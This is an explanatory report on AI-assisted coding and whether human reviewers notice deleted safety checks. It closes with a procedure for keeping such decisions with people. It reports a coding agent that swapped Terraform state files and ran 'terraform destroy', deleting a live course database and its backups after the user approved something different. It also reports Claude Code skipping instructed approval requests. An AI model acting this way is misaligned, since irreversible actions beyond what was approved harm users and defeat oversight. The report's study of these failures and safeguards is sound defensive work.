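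Grigorev was managing both projects with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers and databases to match a written description. He put the new website into the same setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised him to keep them separate. Terraform records what it has already built in a state file, which he had left on his old computer when he changed to a new one. It therefore had no record of the existing platform and began to build everything again.

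Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform files to the new computer and pointed the agent to them for comparison. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real platform. It then said it would run `terraform destroy`, the command that deletes everything listed in the state file, because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting items individually. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and didn't stop it.

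The command deleted the platform's servers, its network and a database holding two and a half years of homework, projects and course results. It also deleted the automatic backups. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

The agent swapped the state files, chose the destructive command and ran it. Grigorev had let it run Terraform commands without reading each plan himself, and he saw the announcement that it was about to destroy something. He did not know about the swap, so he approved a different action from the one the agent carried out.

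Nolan paraphrases Grigorev as saying that he had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. In his own account, Grigorev says he had treated Terraform's planning, building and destroying commands as jobs he could delegate, which "removed the last safety layer." The missing check was his own review, and nobody had deleted any protective code. A review would probably have prevented the deletion, because a list of what Terraform was about to destroy would have included the course database.

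Grigorev calls the destructive command an "auto-approve" command, which suggests that Terraform skipped its usual confirmation prompt, though he doesn't explain who chose that option. He switched on deletion protection only afterwards. This setting blocks the deletion of a database until someone turns the setting off. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, and now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself.

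### The Moonwell pricing error, February 2026

The second incident involved Moonwell, a lending platform that runs on blockchains. Borrowers deposit cryptocurrency as security for their loans, and a component called a price oracle supplies the platform with the value of the deposits. If the value of a deposit falls too far, other users can repay some of the loan and take the deposit in return, a process called liquidation.

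One of the currencies that Moonwell accepts is cbETH, a token that was worth about 1.12 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. To get the price of cbETH in dollars, the oracle should have multiplied two numbers:

$$1.12 \text{ ether per cbETH} \times \$1{,}960 \text{ per ether} \approx \$2{,}200 \text{ per cbETH}$$

The ether price here is calculated from the other two figures. According to the news site ForkLog, a new configuration left out the multiplication and passed on only the first number. From 15 February 2026, the platform therefore valued cbETH at about $1.12. Loans with adequate collateral appeared to have almost none, and automated trading programs quickly began liquidating them. Borrowers lost 1,096 cbETH, according to *DeFi, meet Claude*, published by Protos. At the correct price, that would be about $2.4 million. Moonwell was left with about $1.8 million in loans that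 the remaining deposits did not cover.

Protos traced the error to a pull request from a core Moonwell contributor that listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. That label shows that the contributor used the model, but not who wrote the faulty line or what the contributor asked for. A security auditor at first blamed the AI tool for the error. Web3 Is Going Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss* notes that he later softened this criticism and said that even senior developers could have made the same mistake.

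People had at least two chances to stop the faulty change, first when the contributor submitted the code and again before Moonwell's governance process carried out the formal proposal that put it into effect. Rekt's *Moonwell* asks who has really signed off when people approve AI-written code without understanding it. It's a good question, but approving a faulty change doesn't prove that nobody understood the code, because people also overlook mistakes in code they understand well.

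The absent check was a separate problem from the missing multiplication, which was an ordinary bug. Rekt says that Moonwell trusted the price feed and skipped the sanity check, a test of whether a value is plausible. For example, the platform could have refused to act on any price that had fallen by more than half since the previous reading. The cbETH price fell by more than 99.9%. Such a limit could also block legitimate liquidations during a real crash, so someone would have to choose the threshold carefully and decide what happens when it is reached.

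No one seems to have deleted such a check from Moonwell's code; apparently it never existed or did not cover this case. Moonwell had reason to add one earlier, since Web3 Is Going Great reports that the platform lost almost $3.7 million in November 2025 when it mispriced a different asset. Whoever wrote the faulty line, a reviewer of the pull request would have had to notice that both the multiplication and the price test were missing.

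## Do human reviewers notice when a check is missing?

Reviewers can spot a wrong line by reading it, but nothing on the screen prompts them to look for a missing check. They have to think of a dangerous input themselves and then look for the code that should stop it.

In the infusion pump example, the diff gave some help with the first change. The deleted ceiling appeared with minus signs, so the reviewer at least knew that a check was going, though the diff did not show the hazard. Months later, the reviewer of the import feature would have seen something like this:

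```
+ order = read_prescription(message)
+ run_infusion(order.dose, order.unit, order.concentration)
```

Both lines are correct. A diff compares the new version only with the previous one, so the ceiling no longer appears even as a deletion. To find the problem, the reviewer would have to wonder what happens if a dose arrives in the wrong unit, open the function that the second line calls, and see that it will run the motor at whatever rate it is given.

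None of the studies below tested whether reviewers notice that a safety check has been deleted. The closest experiment tested whether they notice that a check was never written. A deleted check is presumably easier to notice, but the pump's first reviewer noticed the deletion and still approved the change.

### A missing range check and a textbook flaw

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a change to a Java program for managing employees' vacations. Of these, 105 had at least three years' professional programming experience. The change was about 140 lines long and contained a flaw, and the reviewers could see everything they needed to find it.

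The researchers randomly assigned each reviewer one of two versions of the program. One had an SQL injection flaw: it pasted the user's text straight into a database command, so what the user typed could change the command. The other accepted a whole number from the user without checking that it was in a sensible range, and a negative number gave the user an unintended benefit. Both versions lacked an input check, but SQL injection has a recognisable appearance that textbooks teach, while a missing range check looks like ordinary code.

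The researchers didn't mention security before the first review. Afterwards they told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

| Result | SQL injection (80 reviewers) | Missing range check (66 reviewers) |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
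| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

These percentages come from the counts in the paper's tables. Its text gives slightly different figures for the range check, 18% in the first review and 40% overall. The paper also says that reviewers were seven times more likely to find the SQL injection, but that is a ratio of odds:

$$\frac{52/28}{14/52} \approx 6.9$$

In terms of detection rates, 65% is about three times 21%.

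The pump's ceiling is a range check, so the right-hand column is the relevant one. Of the 66 reviewers in that column, 52 (79%) missed the flaw at first, and 45 of those still missed it after the warning. Those 45 make up three-quarters of the 60 participants who never found their flaw. Laziness is an unlikely explanation, because 37 of the 66 (56%) found an ordinary bug that the researchers had planted in the same code. The result is consistent with errors being easier to find than absences, though one bug and one missing check can't show that this is always true.

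Reviewers who didn't notice the missing range check most often blamed a lack of attention (10 mentions) or said they had concentrated on other aspects of the code (9). Eight said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. Those who noticed mostly said that they routinely check inputs. This suggests that reviewers need a habit of asking about values more than a general instruction to be careful. The warning helped 46% of the people who had missed the SQL injection, but only 13% of those who had missed the range check problem. The first group apparently knew the pattern and needed a reminder to look for it. A more specific prompt, such as "What is the largest number that can reach this line?", might have helped the second group more. Braz and colleagues suggest security checklists but didn't test one.

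The participants were volunteers looking at unfamiliar code in an online exercise. People who review their own company's pump software know it better and have more reason to care. They also often review changes much longer than 140 lines.

### Defects that got past Chromium OS reviewers

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) found a similar pattern in real reviews of Chromium OS, an open-source operating system whose developers must get every change reviewed. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* compared 516 reviews in which someone caught a security defect with 374 in which the reviewers approved a change that contributed to one. This is a case-control study, a design common in medicine in which researchers compare groups with different outcomes and look for earlier differences between them.

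| Kind of defect | Reviews that caught one | Reviews that let one through |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Poor coordination between tasks running at the same time | 109 | 13 |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Improper input validation | 9 | 72 |
| Improper access control | 8 | 58 |

Paul and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much a reviewer has to understand. A reviewer can recognise a dangerous function by its name and check the size of a piece of memory by reading a few lines. But a reviewer may have to know where an input comes from and what the rest of the program does with it, or run the code, to see that the input needs a check.

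The table doesn't mean that reviewers miss 89% of input validation defects, because the researchers collected the missed and caught defects separately. They found the missed ones in the project's bug tracker and the caught ones by searching review comments for 105 security-related words. That word list may also exaggerate the contrast. It includes "race", "overflow" and the names of several dangerous functions, but no word specific to range checks. If a reviewer caught a missing check by writing "what if this is negative?", the search would not have found the comment. Still, the word list is unlikely to be the whole explanation for 72 missed defects against 9 caught.

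The study also found that the odds of catching a defect fell by about a quarter for each additional folder a change touched. The odds were 4.55 times as high if the change was a bug fix, perhaps because people read bug fixes with more suspicion. A tidying change like the one to the pump would not get that benefit. Reviewers who had done a larger share of a file's earlier reviews caught more defects. Adding reviewers made no significant difference.

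More surprisingly, people who had done more Chromium OS reviews in total were slightly less likely to catch a defect. Paul and colleagues suggest fatigue or haste as possible reasons. Braz and colleagues found that people who reviewed code more often did better, but they asked about habits over the past year instead of counting all the reviews a person had done in one project. Both results could be right if regular practice helps reviewers but overload makes them miss more defects.

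### Plausible code and unseen actions

Both studies predate today's coding agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers who use these agents. Of those surveyed, 51% said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 55% had difficulty with large or multi-file changes. Only 2% generally found agent-written code no challenge to review. Most (69%) agreed with the statement that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

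How plausible code looks may matter more for spotting missing checks than for spotting other faults. Clumsy code can make a reviewer suspicious enough to look for missing checks. Agent-written code tends to be tidy whether or not a check is missing, so reviewers don't get that clue.

Agents also ask for permission to act while they work, for example to run a command or change a live database, and some actions have effects that never appear in a diff. If an agent changes a dose limit stored in a hospital's database, someone who reviews only the code won't see the change. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type this way. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

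The 61% may overstate the problem, since it includes developers who are lax about only one type of action. The share of all respondents who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. More worryingly, the 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

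The researchers recruited people mainly through LinkedIn and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, so the sample was not random. They discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished implausibly fast. The percentages describe what the remaining 203 people say they do, which may differ from what they do at work and from what developers in general do.

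### Fewer human reviews at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses company records, which avoid the problem of self-reporting. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The company reached the target ten months later, by which time it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

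The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company closed the gap mostly with automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| At least one automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
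| A human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The 68% in the first row includes people who only clicked "approve". The typical reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled while their commented reviews stayed at about three a month, which suggests that most of the extra reviews were less thorough. A silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer failed to read the code, though, since they may have had nothing to say.

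Reviewers don't seem to have reviewed AI-written code less carefully than other code, and the problem seems to have been the volume of work. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, pull requests labelled as AI were as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review.

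Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden, large increase in obvious faults, but poor evidence about missing checks, which usually cause no trouble at first. The measures can also miss defects and incidents, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The company makes customer support software and puts no limit on spending for AI tools, so the results might have been quite different at a medical device maker.

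Evidence from public projects is less consistent. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects. Agents alone had reviewed 59% of the rest, so a person took part in a recorded review of about 16% of the total, although maintainers sometimes inspect a change without recording it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests in AI organisations' open-source projects, and that the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed that gap.

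Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend to the company's. Among agent-written pull requests that projects merged, the share without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the level for human-written ones. But they warn that such findings depend on definitions. Agent-written changes get independent review more often than human-written ones if the developer who gave the agent its task counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if that developer counts as the author.

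The stricter definition makes more sense for a missing check, because a developer who forgot to mention the dose ceiling in the request is unlikely to remember it while reading the resulting code.

Some evidence also suggests that people don't simply approve AI-generated code without scrutiny. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code, though He et al. found no difference at their company. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that such records give limited insight into how an individual reviewer judges a change. For example, extra rounds spent on naming and layout would not restore a missing safety check.

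### Automation bias

People who review AI-written code, or read an AI tool's review of it, may accept the tool's output without enough independent checking, a tendency called automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for instance by accepting an AI edit that deletes the pump's ceiling. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it. For example, if an AI reviewer has no comments on the import feature, a busy colleague may assume that nothing is missing.

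The description of a change can also mislead reviewers. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that developers may accept AI-written descriptions of their pull requests without verifying them, and that the errors then affect every later stage of review. Even an accurate description can mislead. "Remove unreachable code" would have been an accurate summary of the pump deletion at the time, but it would have led the reviewer to expect that the deleted code was clutter.

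Much of the experimental evidence comes from other kinds of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Looking for a missing check takes much more effort than clicking "approve", so, by analogy, code reviewers might behave similarly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which gives advice on supervising agents, states that its evidence on automation bias under time pressure comes from pathology, not software review.

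There is good reason to be careful with the analogy. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when the participants were experts doing tasks close to their real work. A pump engineer reviewing pump software is such an expert, but a general programmer assigned the same pull request may not be.

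In one programming study, cited by Wu and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe it was secure. The evidence that He and colleagues cite on whether developers understand AI-assisted code is mixed. Martin-Lopez and colleagues reported a weaker understanding and sense of ownership. Borg and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which developers extended code that others had written with AI help, and found no sign that it was harder to maintain. These two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a developer can extend a function successfully without knowing why each of its checks is there.

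Explanations from the tool may not help either. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it when verifying the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer can easily verify that the input screen accepts nothing above 100, but the deletion of the pump's ceiling depended on the claim that no other part of the system will ever call this function, which is hard to verify.

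### The case for ending human review

If people are this bad at noticing missing checks, perhaps agents should review code instead. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that coding agents can now do everything that teams want from code review, including finding defects and spreading knowledge, faster and more cheaply than people. He thinks having agents write code and people approve it is a dead end, because people can't reliably find subtle errors in hundreds of plausible lines. Their approval therefore gives only an appearance of safety, and the queue of unreviewed changes grows as agents get faster. He would have an independent agent review most changes, with people stepping in when the agent is uncertain or the change crosses a set risk threshold.

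This is a position paper with no new data, but the evidence above supports many of its claims about people. Most of the reviewers in the Braz experiment didn't notice that the range check was missing, even after a warning, and human review at He and colleagues' company declined under the load.

The claim about agents has weaker support. Monperrus relies partly on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix reported problems in open-source software. Their success rate rose from under 2% to over 70% in roughly two years, but they were given a description of each problem, which they wouldn't have for a missing check. He also cites studies that found AI review comments comparable to those of trained human reviewers. These studies are more relevant, but they don't establish how often either would notice a missing check.

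A reviewing agent would have advantages over a human in some versions of the pump example. If another agent had regenerated the whole function, the reviewing agent could compare the old and new files and list every condition that had disappeared, a tedious job that people do badly. If the ceiling was added after a near miss and the old bug report was still in the system, an agent with access could quickly find the report, which a human reviewer might never look for.

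The original deletion is harder to catch. An agent could trace every route to the function and correctly conclude, as the developer did, that the check can never fire. If the hospital already planned to connect its prescribing system, the plan was probably in someone's email or not written down at all.

An AI reviewer could increase the number of missing checks caught overall while causing people to miss some they would have caught alone. Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI reviewer flags 60 of 100 missing range checks and a person working alone notices 21, the rate in the first review of the Braz experiment. If the person keeps looking independently, the two together should catch about 68. If automation bias makes the person stop looking, they catch 60, still nearly three times what the person would have caught alone. Now suppose ten more checks are missing, and the reasons for them exist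 only in people's memories. The AI reviewer flags none of them, while an engineer who knows the product would have noticed five. If that engineer comes to rely on the tool, the number caught falls from five to zero.

Monperrus partly accepts this exception. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, for regulated code where a named person must be accountable, and for changes "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to". Removing an unexplained check is often a change of this last kind.

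Such a change is hard to recognise when it arrives. Monperrus lists refactoring, meaning tidying that isn't supposed to alter what a program does, among the changes that need only an agent's approval. The pump deletion would have been labelled as refactoring. The exception for regulated code ought to catch it in a medical device, but not in a general-purpose library that the device uses. Elsewhere the system depends on the agent asking for help when it needs to, and Monperrus concedes that a model may silently approve a change when a person would say they were unsure. He also concedes that a reviewing model may miss the same things as the model that wrote the code. His main remedy for silent approvals is to require several agents, possibly built on different models, to agree. That might help when one model misses something the others detect, but if nobody has told any of them about the prescribing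 system, they will all approve the change as confidently as a single agent would.

Likewise, human reviewers can protect an unexplained check only if they know something that isn't in the code, or know whom to ask. The pump's first reviewer only repeated the developer's reasoning, which an agent could have done in a few seconds.

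## What review procedure keeps the decision to remove a check with a person?

A person reviewed and approved the deletion of the infusion pump's ceiling, so requiring human approval for every change would not have prevented it. The reviewer had no particular reason to think about overdoses and may never have heard that the hospital wanted to send orders another way. A better procedure has to show the hazard to someone who understands it.

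The procedure below has seven steps. Nobody seems to have tested them together, and the last column shows what each one rests on.

| Step | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rank code by the harm it can cause | People have time to examine only some changes closely | Engineering judgement |
| 2. Flag every diff that deletes or weakens a check | The author and reviewer may take the check for clutter or not notice that it has gone | Small experiments with coding agents |
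| 3. Put the removal in its own small pull request | Two deleted lines are easy to miss among forty changed ones | Observational data and a survey |
| 4. Have the author name the hazard and show why it no longer applies | The author has to look for a reason, and the reviewer gets a claim to test | A survey of what reviewers want |
| 5. Send the change to a named owner of that hazard who did not write or prompt it | The owner may know things that the code doesn't show | Observational data on familiarity; judgement on independence |
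| 6. If nobody can find a reason for the check, keep it and investigate | A wrong deletion can cost far more than a needless check | Engineering judgement |
| 7. Record the decision | The next developer doesn't have to start again | Engineering judgement |

The ranking determines how much of the procedure a change goes through. A function that starts a pump motor belongs at the top, while one that formats a monthly report belongs near the bottom, where an ordinary review is enough. Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, interviewed a software architect who made a similar distinction. He said that a short-lived prototype may not require anyone to understand each line, but that a database migration requires a precise understanding of every statement.

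A developer can also weaken a check without deleting it, for example by raising the pump's ceiling from 5 to 500 or by replacing the refusal with a log message. The flag should cover these changes too.

### The pump deletion under this procedure

The pump function controls how fast a drug enters a vein, so it gets the highest rank. When the developer submits the tidied code, an automated comparison detects that a condition and a refusal are missing and blocks approval until the developer moves that deletion into a separate pull request.

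The developer then has to write a short statement, which might read:

> Hazard: the pump runs too fast and the patient gets an overdose.
>
> Why the check is no longer needed: the input screen accepts nothing above 100 micrograms an hour.
>
> What this relies on: the screen is the only source of orders.

The last line matters most because it states an assumption that the developer and the reviewer both relied on in the original example without stating it. A developer who writes it down may notice that it has to stay true for as long as the pump is in use.

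The statement goes to the engineer responsible for the overdose hazard. If that engineer has heard about the plan to connect the prescribing system, they reject the deletion. An engineer who hasn't heard may still ask why a function that drives a motor should rely on its callers to be correct, and may check with the people who plan new features. The review might take two people an hour, and its only result would be that two lines of code stay in place.

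The owner could also approve the deletion, because the argument is correct for the current code. The pump would then be as exposed as before. Nothing would flag the import feature months later, because it adds lines without deleting any, and its developer would have to come across the record of the earlier decision to learn that the check had been removed.

The flag can also miss a removed check when an agent regenerates the whole function in a new file, unless the comparison matches conditions across the old and new files. It would have missed the Debian fault, because nobody deleted a safety check there.

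### Why the flag should not depend on the agent

A team could write "ask before removing a safety check" in the instruction file that its coding agent reads, but the agent may not always comply. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) tried a similar instruction on Claude Code in *Hedwig*, while testing their own agent of the same name. The file told Claude Code to get approval before adding public functions or changing a function's signature, which includes the inputs that other code must supply. Two small tasks involved 11 edits, and a separate model judged that four of them needed approval. Claude Code asked about two, but made the two signature changes without asking.

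Hedwig asked about all four, and about two others that didn't need approval. Its approval rules run in an ordinary program outside the language model, so the model can't skip them. Each agent did the tasks once under these rules, and Hedwig's history of working with a cautious developer was invented. The result shows that an agent can ignore such an instruction, but not how often agents do so.

Hedwig also learns from its user and asks less often about the kinds of edits the user keeps approving. This makes sense for routine work but is risky for safety checks. If most deletions of AI-written checks are harmless, a developer will approve many in a row, and Hedwig may have stopped asking by the time an edit would delete a vital check. Hedwig also accepts fixed rules, which it applies before anything it has learned, so removing checks should be covered by a fixed rule.

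The practitioners in Stolze and Strässle's study, which draws on five interviews and a survey of 50 people from a university's alumni network, had reached a similar view. The study describes teams supervising the agent through written guidance, automated checks of its output, and human judgement. Written guidance works only if the agent consults it, so teams typically back it up with an automated rule that applies however the code was written. One interviewee, who later became a co-author of the study, said, "If a rule is relevant, it must be enforced through linting", which means automatic inspection of code for forbidden patterns. None of the five interviewees worked on medical, financial or defence software.

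The deletion warning in Wynter's experiment provides some direct evidence for using flags, but it missed validators that agents deleted from files they kept. A flag for safety checks therefore has to cover deletions within each file.

### The AUMOVIO pilot

*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to leave verification to the agent: the model that wrote some code is poorly placed to judge whether it needs scrutiny. The paper also cites a study by Mitropoulos and colleagues in which the framing of a change swayed automated reviewers. That is a good reason to base the flag on the code alone and not on the description of the change.

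A team from Amazon Web Services and the automotive company AUMOVIO built a coding assistant for software that runs in cars. It has tools for generating functions, editing them, and testing code against a set of rules. The assistant can run the testing tool, called "verify", but developers can also run it at any time on any code, including code that people wrote.

Nine volunteers used the assistant for two weeks on their own production work and then filled in a survey. Verify received four of the ten votes for most-used tool, and the other two tools received three each. The paper presents this as a main finding, but a one-vote lead means very little, and the paper says that only large gaps are informative with so few respondents. One of the nine said the assistant's code always followed the rules, and five said it did most of the time.

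Four of the nine rarely used the assistant, and the team kept no log of how often anyone ran each tool. Developers can forget or neglect a tool they have to start themselves, so the flag for removed checks should run automatically on every pull request.

The more useful result concerns what verify can measure. It relies on regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. A pattern can detect that a function never tests an input for null, but it can't tell whether every caller already guarantees a valid input. Zinovyeva and colleagues applied the rules to AI-generated versions of 822 functions and to the versions that AUMOVIO's engineers had written before the assistant existed:

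| Average rule violations per function | Engineers' code | AI-generated code (five configurations) |
|---|---|---|
| C, coding rules | 2.45 | 1.22 to 1.80 |
| C, architecture rules | 2.20 | 0.54 to 1.84 |
| C++, coding rules | 0.84 | 1.25 to 2.88 |
| C++, architecture rules | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.24 |

C code already running in production vehicles appears worse than the output of every AI configuration. After inspecting the code, the team concluded that functions score better under the rules if they repeat every check. Engineers often leave out a null check because another part of the program makes it unnecessary, and the tool counts this as a violation. The paper warns that adding defensive patterns everywhere raises the score without making the code safer, and that the extra branches can affect its running time. The team did not test whether any of the generated code worked.

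A team that relied on a total score to approve removals could easily miss the loss of an important check. A developer might delete the pump's upper limit, add two pointless null checks and end up with a better score. A flag should therefore list each lost check separately, and a person should decide whether it mattered.

### Who does the work of explaining?

Naming the hazard takes time, and reviewers often do this kind of work now. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports a survey of 239 practitioners about AI-authored pull requests. Of the 128 who gave usable answers to a question about unequal effort, 43% described strain or frustration at having debugging and validation shifted onto them. One objected to a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Requiring a hazard statement shifts some of that work back to the author.

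Survey respondents also said how readily they would accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated tests. For refactoring that claims not to alter behaviour, which is how the pump developer would have described the deletion, 52% were likely to accept a human-written change and 20% an AI-written one. This was the largest gap among eight kinds of change. It may exaggerate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and put more emphasis on human explanation. But the procedure should apply to every removal, whether a person or an AI wrote it, because about half the respondents were likely to accept the human-written version.

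Some of the respondents' habits fit the procedure. Sixty-five percent chose a vague AI-generated description as a reason for postponing or skipping an AI-authored pull request, and 51% chose a very large change that nobody had split up. When asked to propose a team rule, a third of the 171 people with usable answers wanted evidence suited to the type of change, such as a rollback plan for a database migration. Paul and colleagues found that reviewers caught fewer defects when a change touched more folders, which also supports keeping removals small.

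None of this shows that a hazard statement leads to better decisions. An AI tool can write a convincing one in seconds, so the owner should ask the author at least one question about it, such as what else calls the function. An author who hasn't looked at the code will find that question harder to answer well.

### A hazard owner or a senior engineer?

In March 2026 Amazon had to decide who should approve risky changes after its retail website suffered four high-severity incidents in a week. One of them kept shoppers from checking out for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*).

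The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, based on internal documents that several outlets reported, says Amazon would respond by adding "controlled friction" for 90 days to software changes in about 335 critical retail systems, including ordering and payments. Particle.news' *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, lists two-person reviews, mandatory documentation of changes and audits by executives. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which relies on the *Financial Times*, junior and mid-level engineers also needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

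Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools and says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. In the one incident that did involve an AI tool, it says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with that account, although the engineer did choose to follow the advice. The early internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, so someone at the company seems to have disagreed.

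Amazon had faced a similar dispute in February. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let an AI agent "resolve an issue without intervention" and that this had led to outages at Amazon's cloud division. GeekWire reports that Amazon acknowledged one limited disruption and blamed it on a user error in configuring access controls.

The reports of a reset and Amazon's denial can both be true, because extra review of critical systems could apply whether or not an engineer used AI. Ranking each system by its effect on customers and adding a second reviewer would fit the procedure above. The reports appeared as the reset was beginning, too early to show whether it worked.

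A rule requiring senior approval, whether or not Amazon had one, differs from hazard ownership because a senior engineer may know a lot about software but nothing about why the pump has a ceiling. In Paul and colleagues' study, familiarity with a file helped reviewers catch defects, but more reviewing across the whole project did not. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 15% of those who proposed a team rule wanted risky changes to go to the relevant expert or stakeholder, such as the person responsible for login and permissions.

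There is less evidence on independent review. Zinovyeva and colleagues point out that it is established practice in safety-critical work. It also guards against an author forgetting the same thing twice.

### When nobody can find a reason

If the developer can't find the reason for a check, the procedure is to keep it, because wrongly deleting a check can cost far more than keeping a needless one. Suppose that keeping a needless check costs $500 in reading and testing time over the product's life, and that an overdose costs $5 million, counting only money. Deleting the check is cheaper on average only if the chance that it will ever prevent an overdose is below 1 in 10,000. A developer who has looked for a reason and failed to find one can't be sure the chance is that low.

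In software that runs inside a device, extra branches take up scarce memory and make timing harder to analyse, so the team should set a deadline for investigating the check. If the developer has listed every current and planned caller of the function, and none can pass it a harmful value, the owner can reasonably approve the deletion without learning why the check was there.

An AI tool that relies on old documents, as Amazon's tool relied on an old wiki, may find an explanation that was once accurate but is now out of date. The developer needs to confirm the explanation against the current code before using it to justify removing the check.

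### Would sign-off become a rubber stamp?

Requiring someone's approval doesn't ensure that they think before giving it. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers' silent approvals roughly doubled as pull requests multiplied. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 78% of respondents said more pull requests had needed review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects.

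Stolze and Strässle heard similar complaints. One interviewee estimated that reviewing an AI-generated implementation by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. Another described a project in which AI-generated changes accumulated for several months without enough review, until the team had to discard and rebuild a substantial feature.

If hazard owners had to approve every change under these conditions, their approval would probably become a formality. Instead, they review only changes that delete or weaken a check in high-harm code. Suppose a team merges 400 pull requests a month, of which 20 delete or weaken a check and five of those affect high-harm code. At half an hour each, reviewing the five would take the owners two and a half hours a month, compared with 200 hours for all 400.

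These numbers are invented, and the real load could be much heavier. Coding agents often add needless guards, so a team that regularly removes them might flag hundreds of deletions a month. The ranking then has to be strict, because a team that gives half its code the top rank will soon overload the code's owners.

Developers seem to prefer selective interruptions. Of the 21 software engineers Shukla and colleagues surveyed, 11 wanted a coding agent to consult them at key milestones, and two wanted it to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worries were subtle bugs that pass review (13 engineers) and losing their own understanding of the code (12). The survey was small and covered developers' preferences for working with an agent, which may not match what catches the most missing checks.

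Nobody seems to have compared how many dangerous removals get through under selective review and under review of every change. The case for selective review is therefore an inference from He and colleagues' data, in which the volume of work seemed to be the main problem. Selective review could also make unflagged changes riskier, if reviewers take the lack of a flag as a sign of safety.

A team can at least test whether its owners are paying attention by occasionally submitting a fake request to remove a vital check, with a plausible justification, in a copy of the code that can't reach the product. If the owners approve eight out of ten such requests, they need either fewer changes to review or more time for each.

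## What should be written down about a check, and does the record help?

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to an unprotected number conversion. Software in a navigation computer tried to convert a figure related to horizontal velocity into a whole number, but the figure was too large and the computer shut down. The backup ran the same software and had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier.

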